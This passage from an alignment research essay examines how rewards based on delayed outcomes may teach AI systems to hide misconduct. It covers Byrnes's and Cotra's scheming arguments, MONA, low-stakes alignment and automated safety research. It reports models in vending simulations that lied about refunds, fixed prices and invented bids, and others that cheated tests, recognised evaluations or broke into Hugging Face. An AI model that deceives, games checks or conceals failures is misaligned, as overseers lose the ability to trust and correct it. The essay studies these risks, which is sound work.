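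If the model ends up cheating subtly on all 100 tasks, people will discover 5 cases instead of about 32. Reports of cheating will fall by 85%, even though the model cheats as often as before.

Training might instead make the model honest on 85 of the tasks and leave it cheating on the other 15 in the same mix of ways as before. People would again discover about 5 cases of cheating (15 × 0.325), so the developer couldn't tell from that number which model she had. The apparent successes would probably mislead her into preferring the subtle cheat, which seems to succeed on 95 tasks, over the mostly honest model, which seems to succeed on about 53.

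This result depends on the gap between the two discovery rates. If people discovered half of the subtle cases, subtle cheating would score −0.5 and honest work would score higher.

### Why Byrnes expects the AI to learn not to get caught

Byrnes makes a general version of this argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the AI's visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks almost every reward that AI researchers use is behaviorist, whether it counts points in a game or comes from a second model trained on examples of good and bad behaviour.

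It also applies to the reward in his own billion-dollar example. Waiting a year reveals more facts, but the AI still gets the same reward for a lie that leaves no evidence as it would for telling the truth.

An AI learns a rule partly by breaking it and being penalised. Because nobody catches every violation, the rewards favour following the rules only some of the time. They consistently favour following the rules except when the AI can get away with breaking them, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn that motive instead.

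He also thinks this could happen gradually. An AI might start by leaving out a detail barely worth mentioning, then write reports that are hard to follow, and eventually hide the evidence of what it did. After a reader's comments, he gave this point less weight, and he accepts that AI assistants might catch enough misconduct to stop a similarly capable AI from getting far in this progression. He still expects the AI to want to misbehave whenever it is sure it won't be noticed.

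Developers can also give an AI a false opportunity to misbehave and penalise it if it does. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several failed escapes. The prisoner would still leave if a riot killed the guards and left the front door open, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him prefer prison.

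The comparison works only if the AI already wants something it could get by breaking the rules. A child who burns her hand on a stove doesn't wait for a safer time to touch it, because she gains nothing by touching it. Byrnes's AI resembles the prisoner because it wants the button pressed, but a model with no strong aim beyond its current task may not.

Byrnes's argument is mainly about brain-like AI. He thinks it would apply equally to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from trial and reward, but that today's models get more of their abilities from the text they learned from. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since training often misses strategies that would have scored well.

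### Cotra's version

Ajeya Cotra made a similar argument three years earlier in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company called Magma that trains an AI called Alex, largely on people's ratings, until it can do scientific research. By then Alex knows it is a model in training and understands what its raters like.

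This lets Alex do what Cotra calls playing the training game, which means making its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly disregarding what Magma intended whenever that would score higher. For example, if the raters are wrong about some fact, Alex scores better by agreeing with them. If Alex manages a supply chain, it can score better by raising everyday efficiency at the risk of a rare but costly shortage, because raters notice the efficiency more.

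Magma could penalise Alex based on delayed outcomes. When it discovers that it once rewarded Alex for something bad, it would change that reward to a large negative value and train on the correction. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the bad behaviour that Magma can detect. But it also changes Alex's best-scoring strategy from avoiding what raters would notice at the time to avoiding anything they could plausibly punish later.

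She therefore expects the penalties to select for patience. Honesty could tie with playing the training game only if Magma removed every situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would score higher. Even then, the two would only score the same, so training would not favor honesty.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes Cotra's scenario as a ratchet. Each time the developers catch and punish misconduct, a more patient or harder-to-detect version of the same strategy remains, until they see no misconduct at all. This continues because the developers want useful work from the AI, so they train against each incident instead of pausing.

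Cotra assumes a company that is racing ahead and takes only the simplest precautions. She isn't confident even about that case, and she says many researchers expect ordinary safety training to prevent such an outcome fairly easily.

### Could penalties teach honesty instead?

Some people told Cotra that honesty might be especially simple or natural for a model to learn, so training would settle on it even if dishonesty scored somewhat higher. This is plausible in some cases. An AI that cheats only when nobody will find out has to predict what people will find out, which an honest AI doesn't need to do. Training also can't reward a trick that the model never tries. If the model in the earlier example had known only the crude way to cheat, the penalties would have pushed it towards honest work, and it might never have found the subtle way.

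That makes the first attempts important. Suppose a model permanently stops cheating if people catch all of its first five attempts. If they catch 90% of attempts, the chance that it stops is 59% (0.9⁵), but if they catch a third, the chance is about 0.4%. Early attempts are probably clumsy, and a developer can keep the catch rate high by starting with tasks that experts can check thoroughly. Delayed outcomes don't suit this stage, because the model would keep cheating for months before the first penalty arrived.

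Byrnes doesn't think a preference for simple rules will keep an AI honest. A game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a far more capable AI can surely learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will notice. That preference could decide between two rules that fit the AI's experience equally well, but he expects the AI to have seen that sneaky rule-breaking gets better results. Cotra thinks it would be dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce an AI scientist but too weak to find a strategy that reliably scores higher than honesty.

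These are arguments and analogies, not experiments. *Physics of RL* adds a toy mathematical model of when training favours reasoning about the reward over simply doing what earns it. In this model, such reasoning takes over if the training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. This supports Cotra's expectation about AIs trained on a wide range of tasks. However, an AI that thinks about its reward needn't be dishonest, and nobody knows how well the model describes real training.

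Existing AI systems provide evidence for both sides. Byrnes accepts that training on people's ratings hasn't produced language models that want to escape and seize power, which he attributes partly to how weak that kind of training is. He notes that models trained on automatically checked answers have often lied and cheated. Developers have become better at removing such behaviour, but he finds this unimpressive because OpenAI's o3 told very obvious lies, and everybody knows how to train those away.

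Cotra foresaw that both sides might keep citing the same evidence for years. Researchers see bad behaviour disappear and stay away when they devise new tests, whether the safety training works or the models are anticipating the tests.

An unusually thorough search could sometimes settle the question, as the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients did for corporate fraud. In the earlier example, an expert who could recognise subtle cheating and examined all 100 tasks would find 100 cases in one model's work and 15 in the other's. But the developer chose to rely on delayed outcomes because she didn't have such an expert.

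### A longer wait can teach the AI to plan past it

The natural remedy for failures that come to light too late is to wait longer before evaluating the work, but some alignment researchers worry that a longer wait could change how far ahead the AI plans.

Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and scores each program on its first hour in use. The AI learns to score well by making that hour look better than it was, perhaps by hiding users' complaints. Weeks later the company notices that customers are leaving, finds the hidden complaints, and trains the AI on those cases as examples of what not to do.

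The AI might learn not to hide complaints, or it might learn to hide only those that nobody will trace. The second requires it to care about what people find out weeks later, so a company that meant to train a programmer for short tasks would have produced one with long-term aims. This would resemble overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general lesson, because the AI would have learned which misdeeds the company happened to notice.

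Something similar can happen even if the developer never trains on late results and only uses them to choose between models. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 are honest, 35 cheat without thinking beyond the current week, and 5 cheat only in ways that will stay hidden for a year. A developer who waits a year will reject the 35 and keep the other 65. The share of cheats falls from 40% to about 8%, which is a good reason to wait. But the remaining cheats are all patient ones, and she has more reason to trust them after a clean year. If only 5 of the 100 had been honest and 90 had been short-sighted cheats, half of the 10 survivors would be patient cheats.

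The benefit of a longer wait therefore depends on how common honesty is among the candidates and how hard it is to hide a failure for that long. Hiding a failure perfectly for years may be very difficult even for a highly capable AI. Some failures would be discovered, and a company harmed by them would have good reason to be alarmed, as it would be by a dishonest accountant. It would have less reason if the harm fell on other people. Even an alarmed company may not fix the underlying problem, because the quickest response to each discovery is to penalise that behaviour and carry on.

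Another weakness of a fixed waiting period is that the AI knows when it ends. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes tells the AI that he will wait one year. A problem that takes 18 months to surface would always appear after that wait had ended. If he chose a wait at random between one and three years and kept the date secret, there would be a 75% chance that he was still waiting when the problem surfaced. The average wait would be two years, and he would still miss a problem that took four years to surface.

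### What the vending machines' balances left out

Experiments with simulated businesses show how much misconduct a financial result can conceal. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an AI model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model's score is its bank balance at the end. The test resembles Byrnes's billion-dollar task, but without the year of due diligence. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs also examines the transcripts, including some of the models' reasoning.

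*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat the previous record of $5,478, partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that a later model, Opus 5, invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rivals.

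Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three newer models, each of which ran the business six times. None of them colluded with competitors, but all three deceived suppliers.

| Model | Average final balance | Misconduct in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | False claim of a refund, price-fixing, lies to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented bids, broken agreements, ignored complaints |
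| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made-up price histories, false claims about agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | A written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Keeping goods it had not paid for |

An owner who saw only the balances would not learn what is in the last column. If anything, not paying for goods made GPT-6 Sol's balance look better.

A year of due diligence would probably uncover some of this. A supplier knows when it hasn't been paid and has good reason to complain. A customer who doesn't get a refund knows too, but may not bother to pursue a few dollars. Suppliers that cut their prices because of an invented price history can't easily discover the lie, and someone who buys water from a cartel sees only a high price. So Byrnes's year of waiting would expose GPT-6 Sol's misconduct more easily than Opus 5.5's.

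The balance can also make the better-behaved model look worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, and less price-fixing. But it earned much less than Opus 4.7, so an owner who chose by balance would have chosen the less honest model. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a membership. Gullibility and poor negotiating seem to explain its low balance, so the result doesn't show that honesty lowers earnings.

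When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical opportunity, the reason seemed to be the possible consequences. Before agreeing to fix prices in one case, it considered whether anyone would report it and decided that the simulation allowed the arrangement. It then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude, citing ethics and integrity. Byrnes and Cotra would expect training with penalties to cause a shift from principle to caution. But Andon Labs didn't compare training methods, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what drives its behaviour.

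Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would differ this much about one time in ten, so the difference could be chance. Fable 5 also sent its competitors about six times as many emails, which gave it more opportunities to collude. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate with competitors was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

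In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily people could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. The model may just as well have had clearer training about fraud than about price-fixing. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeatedly offering a model the same harmful act and varying only the chance of discovery.

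Misconduct didn't guarantee a good result. Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every setting Andon Labs tried, and finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. An owner therefore can't tell from the balance whether the AI cheated.

All of this happened in simulations, and the models often recognised that. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer who was only part of the simulation. The models had also been told to maximise profits at all costs, as Futurism's headline indicates, so their behaviour may not predict how they would act in real work. Still, the runs show that a model can produce a good bank balance alongside misconduct that the balance doesn't reveal. The runs tested finished models, so they aren't evidence that training on bank balances teaches concealment.

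An owner could learn a great deal by reading the transcripts, as Andon Labs did. But if she penalised the AI for what she found, the training would favour both honesty and misconduct that doesn't show up in transcripts.

### Rewarding each step instead of the result

A developer could remove the reward for long schemes by not training on late results. Farquhar and colleagues proposed one such method in 2025, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). An overseer judges each step when the AI proposes it, taking into account how she expects it to turn out. Training then makes the AI more or less likely to choose that step based on her judgement, and ignores what happens afterwards.

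In ordinary training on outcomes,

score of a step = its immediate reward + all later rewards.

In MONA,

score of a step = its immediate reward + the overseer's approval of that step.

Suppose the AI that runs the fourth bakery keeps vague sales records in January, which help it pass off a bad year as a good one in December. Ordinary training gives the January records part of the credit for December's reward. With MONA, a consultant scores the record-keeping in January, and would probably give it a low score. Even if she sees nothing wrong, December's reward doesn't raise the January score, so the success of the deception never teaches the AI that vague records lead to a higher reward.

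The drawback is that the AI can learn only from what the overseer can foresee. If it proposes a site that the consultant thinks is hopeless, she scores it low, even if the shop would have earned twice as much there. Over many decisions, an AI trained on results might discover methods that no consultant would have approved. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks this restriction would make the AI much less capable. He thinks developers already do something similar when they train chatbots on people's ratings, and that this limits the harm. He worries that they will give up this kind of training as they look for more capable systems.

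MONA also leaves the AI free to mislead the overseer about a single step. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on customers' immediate ratings, and the chatbots learned to do this. A good consultant is harder to fool than a customer, but then the developer needs one for every step she scores. MONA therefore returns to expert evaluation rather than repairing Byrnes's proposal, and the AI loses whatever it could have learned only from results.

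A developer could still use delayed outcomes to choose the overseers, by keeping the consultants who approved plans that did well. That would improve the overseers' foresight without directly rewarding the AI for a distant outcome. But if the AI hid its failures, some failed plans would look successful, and the developer would keep the consultants who had approved them.

A post from Redwood Research suggests reducing what the AI gains by hiding things. The proposal applies to an AI whose unintended desires take little to satisfy, such as a desire for a high score. After every task, the developer would give the AI nearly the full reward unless she caught it undermining her control, and she would add a small bonus for good work. The post compares the AI to a dog. A hungry dog may work harder for food while its trainer is watching, but it has more reason to look for food elsewhere when it is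 out of sight, as an AI mostly is when nobody can check its work.

In Byrnes's arrangement, by contrast, the AI gets nothing unless it reaches the target. An AI that is already nearly satisfied has little reason to fake a result, but it may also try less hard to achieve one, as Redwood Research accepts. If the AI also has more ambitious aims that it hides, those aims could determine what it does once its simpler desires are satisfied.

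The developer would first have to find out what the AI wants. When Redwood Research tried its procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a charity donation, and in the other it refused to choose.

### Hiding, falsifying and waiting

An AI could try to get a reward it hasn't earned by hiding a failure, falsifying the measurement, or behaving well until the reward has arrived. The table uses the battery company from the billion-dollar example.

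| What the AI does | Example | Premise that fails | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the failure | It pays customers whose batteries caught fire to keep quiet | Somebody notices, and the news reaches the owner | Closer inspection, and an easy way to complain |
| Falsifies the measurement | It invents safety tests that the batteries passed | The AI can't falsify the results | Records that outsiders make and keep |
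| Acts after the reward | It stops testing the batteries once the owner has pressed the button | The failure becomes visible within the waiting period | Further rewards that the AI could still lose |

A longer wait helps most when the AI is hiding a problem that already exists. If it is hiding battery fires, for example, more batteries will catch fire over time, and more customers will have to keep quiet for the fires to stay secret, so one of them may eventually talk.

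Waiting for real-world outcomes helps less if the AI has falsified the measurement. An owner who relies on false safety records can wait five years and still believe that her batteries are safe, even if all her customers know they are dangerous. The bank balance in Byrnes's example is a good measurement partly because a bank keeps it and has its own reasons to keep it accurate. He has no equally independent record of whether the company behaved well.

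If the AI is behaving well only until it receives the reward, the owner has no failure to find before then. The batteries are safe, the tests are genuine, and an expert who examined everything would correctly report no problems. Extending the wait from one year to two is useful because the AI behaves well for another year, but it only postpones the change in behavior.

The owner can keep some influence by promising more rewards, which the AI would lose if it stopped cooperating. This works as long as the AI expects to get more by cooperating than by taking the rewards for itself. Cotra's worst case begins when the AI no longer expects this. Alex has behaved well in every situation Magma could check, but once it can secure its own rewards, Magma can no longer penalise it.

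## Work whose failure comes too late to correct

Once Alex can secure its own rewards, Magma may see the failure but can no longer correct it. Waiting for results only makes sense if somebody can discover and correct each failure before it does unacceptable harm.

### When a mistake is affordable

Suppose a town builds a footbridge that an AI designed, and a flaw in the design will make it collapse under a crowd of 500. A crowd that size gathers on the bridge about once in 20 years, so the town probably won't discover the flaw in the first year. It is more likely to discover the flaw if it waits longer, but only when the bridge collapses with 500 people on it. An engineer can find the flaw without hurting anybody by loading the empty bridge with water tanks.

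Engineers would still learn from the collapse. If the AI had designed 200 bridges in the same way, they could close and strengthen the other 199. So the harm depends on how much damage one failure does and how many more happen before people can respond.

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of an AI's decisions matters much, so that people care only about its average behaviour over a long period. That period must be much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the AI. The definition excludes any AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

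He also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, supposing that the AI decides well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can train the AI on a decision's results. Over T decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved AI, to roughly

ρ × k × √T.

The worst possible loss over T decisions is ρT, and the aim is to limit the loss to about k ÷ √T of that. If k is 100, that share is 10% after a million decisions and 1% after 100 million. A longer waiting period raises k, and doubling k quadruples the number of decisions needed to reach the same share.

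The AI can do at most ρk damage before anybody retrains it. A shop's complaints system that can waste at most $50 on each complaint and answers 1,000 complaints before retraining can lose at most $50,000. A single decision about the footbridge can kill hundreds of people. If an AI takes control of its own training, the developer has no later decisions in which to recover the loss.

Even low-stakes work can go wrong. The calculation assumes that the developer can tell how good each decision was. Christiano accepts that she can't do this exactly, partly because the relevant facts may take years to emerge. He also warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

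In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that humanity will probably survive if this process works for AI, so researchers should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. Slow feedback is one reason it can fail. For example, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use.

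Another cause is not knowing what to look for. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for people's garages. It works as advertised, and its owner publishes the plans without asking whether somebody could easily turn it into a bomb. The generator might well pass Byrnes's year of due diligence, since the customers would be happy and nobody would have broken the law. By the time somebody built a bomb, the plans would already be widely available.

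One reader objected that trial and error works to varying degrees, because fields differ in how quickly and clearly they provide feedback, and researchers can often restate a problem so that they can experiment on it. The footbridge example supports this objection, because the engineer can test with water tanks in an afternoon instead of waiting 20 years. However, she has to know that crowds are the danger and have a safe way to imitate one.

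### Why safety research has no load test

Byrnes puts alignment research in the same class as bridge building, and alignment research may be harder to test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines a leading plan for making very powerful AI safe. Under this plan, each generation of AI helps researchers study the next. People and AI systems together estimate the probability that the new generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new generation and uses it to help study its own successor.

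Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI researchers are not scheming or deliberately sabotaging the work. They also set aside the case where everybody knows that nobody has found a way to make the next system safe. They argue that the plan could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it takes it. So researchers have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal workings. They then have to judge what these results imply about a system with real power.

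Recent evidence supports this premise. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models researchers had intentionally trained to be misaligned. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them.

The next premise is that people judge such evidence in consistently flawed ways. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence. An AI that learns from flawed judgements will repeat the flaws, and its remaining errors will tend to be those its reviewers miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

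Reviewers may also have little time to look. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 AI transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These reviewers look for harmful behaviour rather than bad science, but research output is growing too.

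Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors that people have already caught. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. This is good evidence that AI systems produce misleading work, but it can't show how much of that work people miss.

Another premise concerns how people combine the evidence. Suppose a developer has no idea whether a new system is scheming and starts with a 50% probability that it is. Ten research papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the system is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds that the system is honest rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

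But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass all ten studies as easily as an honest one. Allowing for that chance, the probability of scheming is about 9%, some 90 times higher. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it, so the developer would still be far too confident even if every paper were correct given its assumptions.

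Using AIs as researchers could make this problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots. Human researchers share assumptions too, but usually to a lesser degree. The developer is mistaken to count one piece of evidence ten times, even if the theory is true.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people may discover that an assessment was wrong only after the developer has deployed the system. Experiments and a better theory eventually forced physicists to abandon the aether, and believing in it for too long did little harm. But a developer who wrongly believes that a very powerful AI is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

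This last premise depends on how powerful the system is. OpenAI was still able to contain its agents after they broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the behaviours that led to the incident and concluded that current alignment tests don't screen for most of them. An automated testing system could elicit the behaviours once the researchers had described them to it, but it needed a lot of computing power.

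Researchers learned of this failure from real-world events after the tests had missed it, and they used it to improve the tests. Waiting for outcomes worked here because the agents couldn't stop OpenAI from intervening. The incident supports Bowkis and colleagues' claim that the tests are weak, but it also shows that a wrong safety assessment isn't always fatal. Bowkis and colleagues describe a way the plan could fail but don't estimate how likely that is.

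### How much of the work can experiments check?

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research does provide usable feedback. He divides research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear measurement improves | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics, with judgement about what they mean | Finding out which kinds of training make a model deceptive |
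| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Judging an overall strategy for controlling systems that don't exist yet |

Carlsmith calls research conceptual when there is no good way to check it. Relativity took a great conceptual leap, but he doesn't count it because other people could check it with experiments and mathematics. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy or in forecasting the distant future, where disagreements can last for generations.

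One commenter thought Carlsmith had underrated the thinking that normal science requires. The commenter had found two figures for how long certain chemical signals in the brain take to be reabsorbed, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers, so somebody has to suspect that one experiment measured something else, such as how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. Carlsmith agreed that this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that further experiments can probably test the idea once somebody has it.

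His main hope is that AI systems will first automate the research that experiments can check, and that this will make the rest of the research easier to evaluate. These systems could run huge numbers of experiments on methods of helping human reviewers, on models' internal workings, and on how behaviour in one setting carries over to another. For example, researchers who can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones could train a model only on the easy ones. If it also does well on the medium ones, they have some reason to trust it on the hard ones.

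A reader objected that this method might teach the model to write answers that look right to the graders. The model would then do well on the easy and medium problems, where convincing answers are mostly good ones, and fail on the hard ones, where an answer can be convincing without being good. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar objection, that confirming a skill has carried over to a task requires someone who can evaluate the task.

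The difficulty might also be permanent. The commenter who had contrasted alignment research with capabilities research, which developers can judge by revenue, concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate no matter how hard people work on automating alignment. In that case, slowing capabilities research by law may be the only remedy. Carlsmith basically agreed that this was possible, and he also considers restraint extremely important.

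Carlsmith therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. But he accepts that somebody must then combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. Whoever does this can also mistake ten papers for ten independent pieces of evidence.

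### Two tests of automated researchers

Two studies from 2026 tested what AI researchers can do with and without a clear measurement. Both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested "number go up" research on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. They measured each problem with three to five public benchmarks. For each one, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the scores.

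For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before).

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of the scores is zero. A method that scored 60% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third would get 0%, while one that scored 30% on all three would get 30%. This stopped the agents from scoring well by fixing only the easiest part of a problem.

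The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case, their top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. But the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score.

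Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. They excluded these attempts from the results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to normal science. They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike the data it learned from. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work.

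The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

One agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. The reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The same error would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where an agent might look for deception in six ways, find none, and conclude that none exists.

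The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in any round, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the AI reviewers might not recognise good research either, because the study had no good papers to test them on.

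Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all of the same failures when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they have not yet tested newer models.

The contrast suggests that Opus 4.8 was much better at improving a score than at deciding whether it had answered a question. The comparison is imperfect because beating an idea that took eight hours is easier than matching a paper that took months. Neither study tested conceptual research. Chen and colleagues had benchmarks for every problem, and Kirgis and colleagues had experts who already knew the subject well, but no such benchmarks or experts exist for a danger that nobody has recognised yet.

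### Trying it on weaker models

A developer can make failure less dangerous by testing a safety method on a model too weak to do serious harm. If the method fails, she can discard it and try another.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the results carry over. They tested their methods on larger models and also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a test of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for a small step from one model to the next, though the early version had already received some alignment training and the test covered only known problems.

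Many small steps can still carry a large risk. If each generation's assessment has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Testing a weak model also can't reveal a failure that requires abilities the model lacks. For example, a model that can't recognise a test can't behave well only during tests. Bowkis and colleagues note that today's models are often easy to catch because they write down what they intend to do or take obviously deceptive actions. A method that works on them might fail on a model that does neither.

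Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on the failures that appeared in past generations of models to predict which new failures will appear in the next. This would make good use of delayed outcomes, because each generation's failures would become training data. But there have been few generations, and the forecaster would be least reliable where the next model differed most from its predecessors.

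### Releasing it in stages

A developer can also release a system to a few users before everyone else. In Christiano's terms, this reduces the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can correct it. The developer can also reduce the harm each decision can do by denying the system access to money, other computers or its own training.

Staged release works best for catching frequent failures. Suppose a system fails badly once per 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the developer releases the system to users who give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times on the first day. That is tolerable if each failure means a wrong refund, but not if one of them could kill thousands of people.

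The first stage also has to be the safest, and at AI companies it may not be. Developers usually use their most capable systems inside the company first, to write code and help train the systems' successors. Pistillo and colleagues report that the year's first series of serious but containable losses of control all began in internal use. An AI system that helps build and test its successor has more opportunity to cause lasting harm than one that answers questions for a thousand customers. Keeping a system inside the company therefore limits the number of users without necessarily reducing the potential harm.

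### Using answers that the model hasn't seen

Researchers can also test an AI on problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using research that scientists finished after the model's training data ended. Researchers then don't have to wait for the result, and the model can't have memorised it. Older models give researchers more problems to choose from, because scientists have finished more work since those models' training data ended.

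Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers in their study because their agents could search the web and might have found a published answer. The original researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could recognise errors that an ordinary reviewer might miss. But each paper took an expert days to review, so the study covered only two.

Researchers could also use finished research to test the people who supervise AI. They could give non-experts an AI assistant and a problem that specialists have already solved, then count how often the non-experts accept a wrong answer. A developer would then have a measured error rate for her review process before relying on it for a question that nobody can answer yet.

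The known answers might be wrong, however. A test based on the physics of 1880 would have penalised an AI for doubting the aether. Finished research also consists of problems people have solved, whereas the developer most needs help with unsolved ones. Even if an AI does well on 50 finished projects, somebody still has to judge whether the safety of a much more powerful system is a similar enough problem for that record to count.
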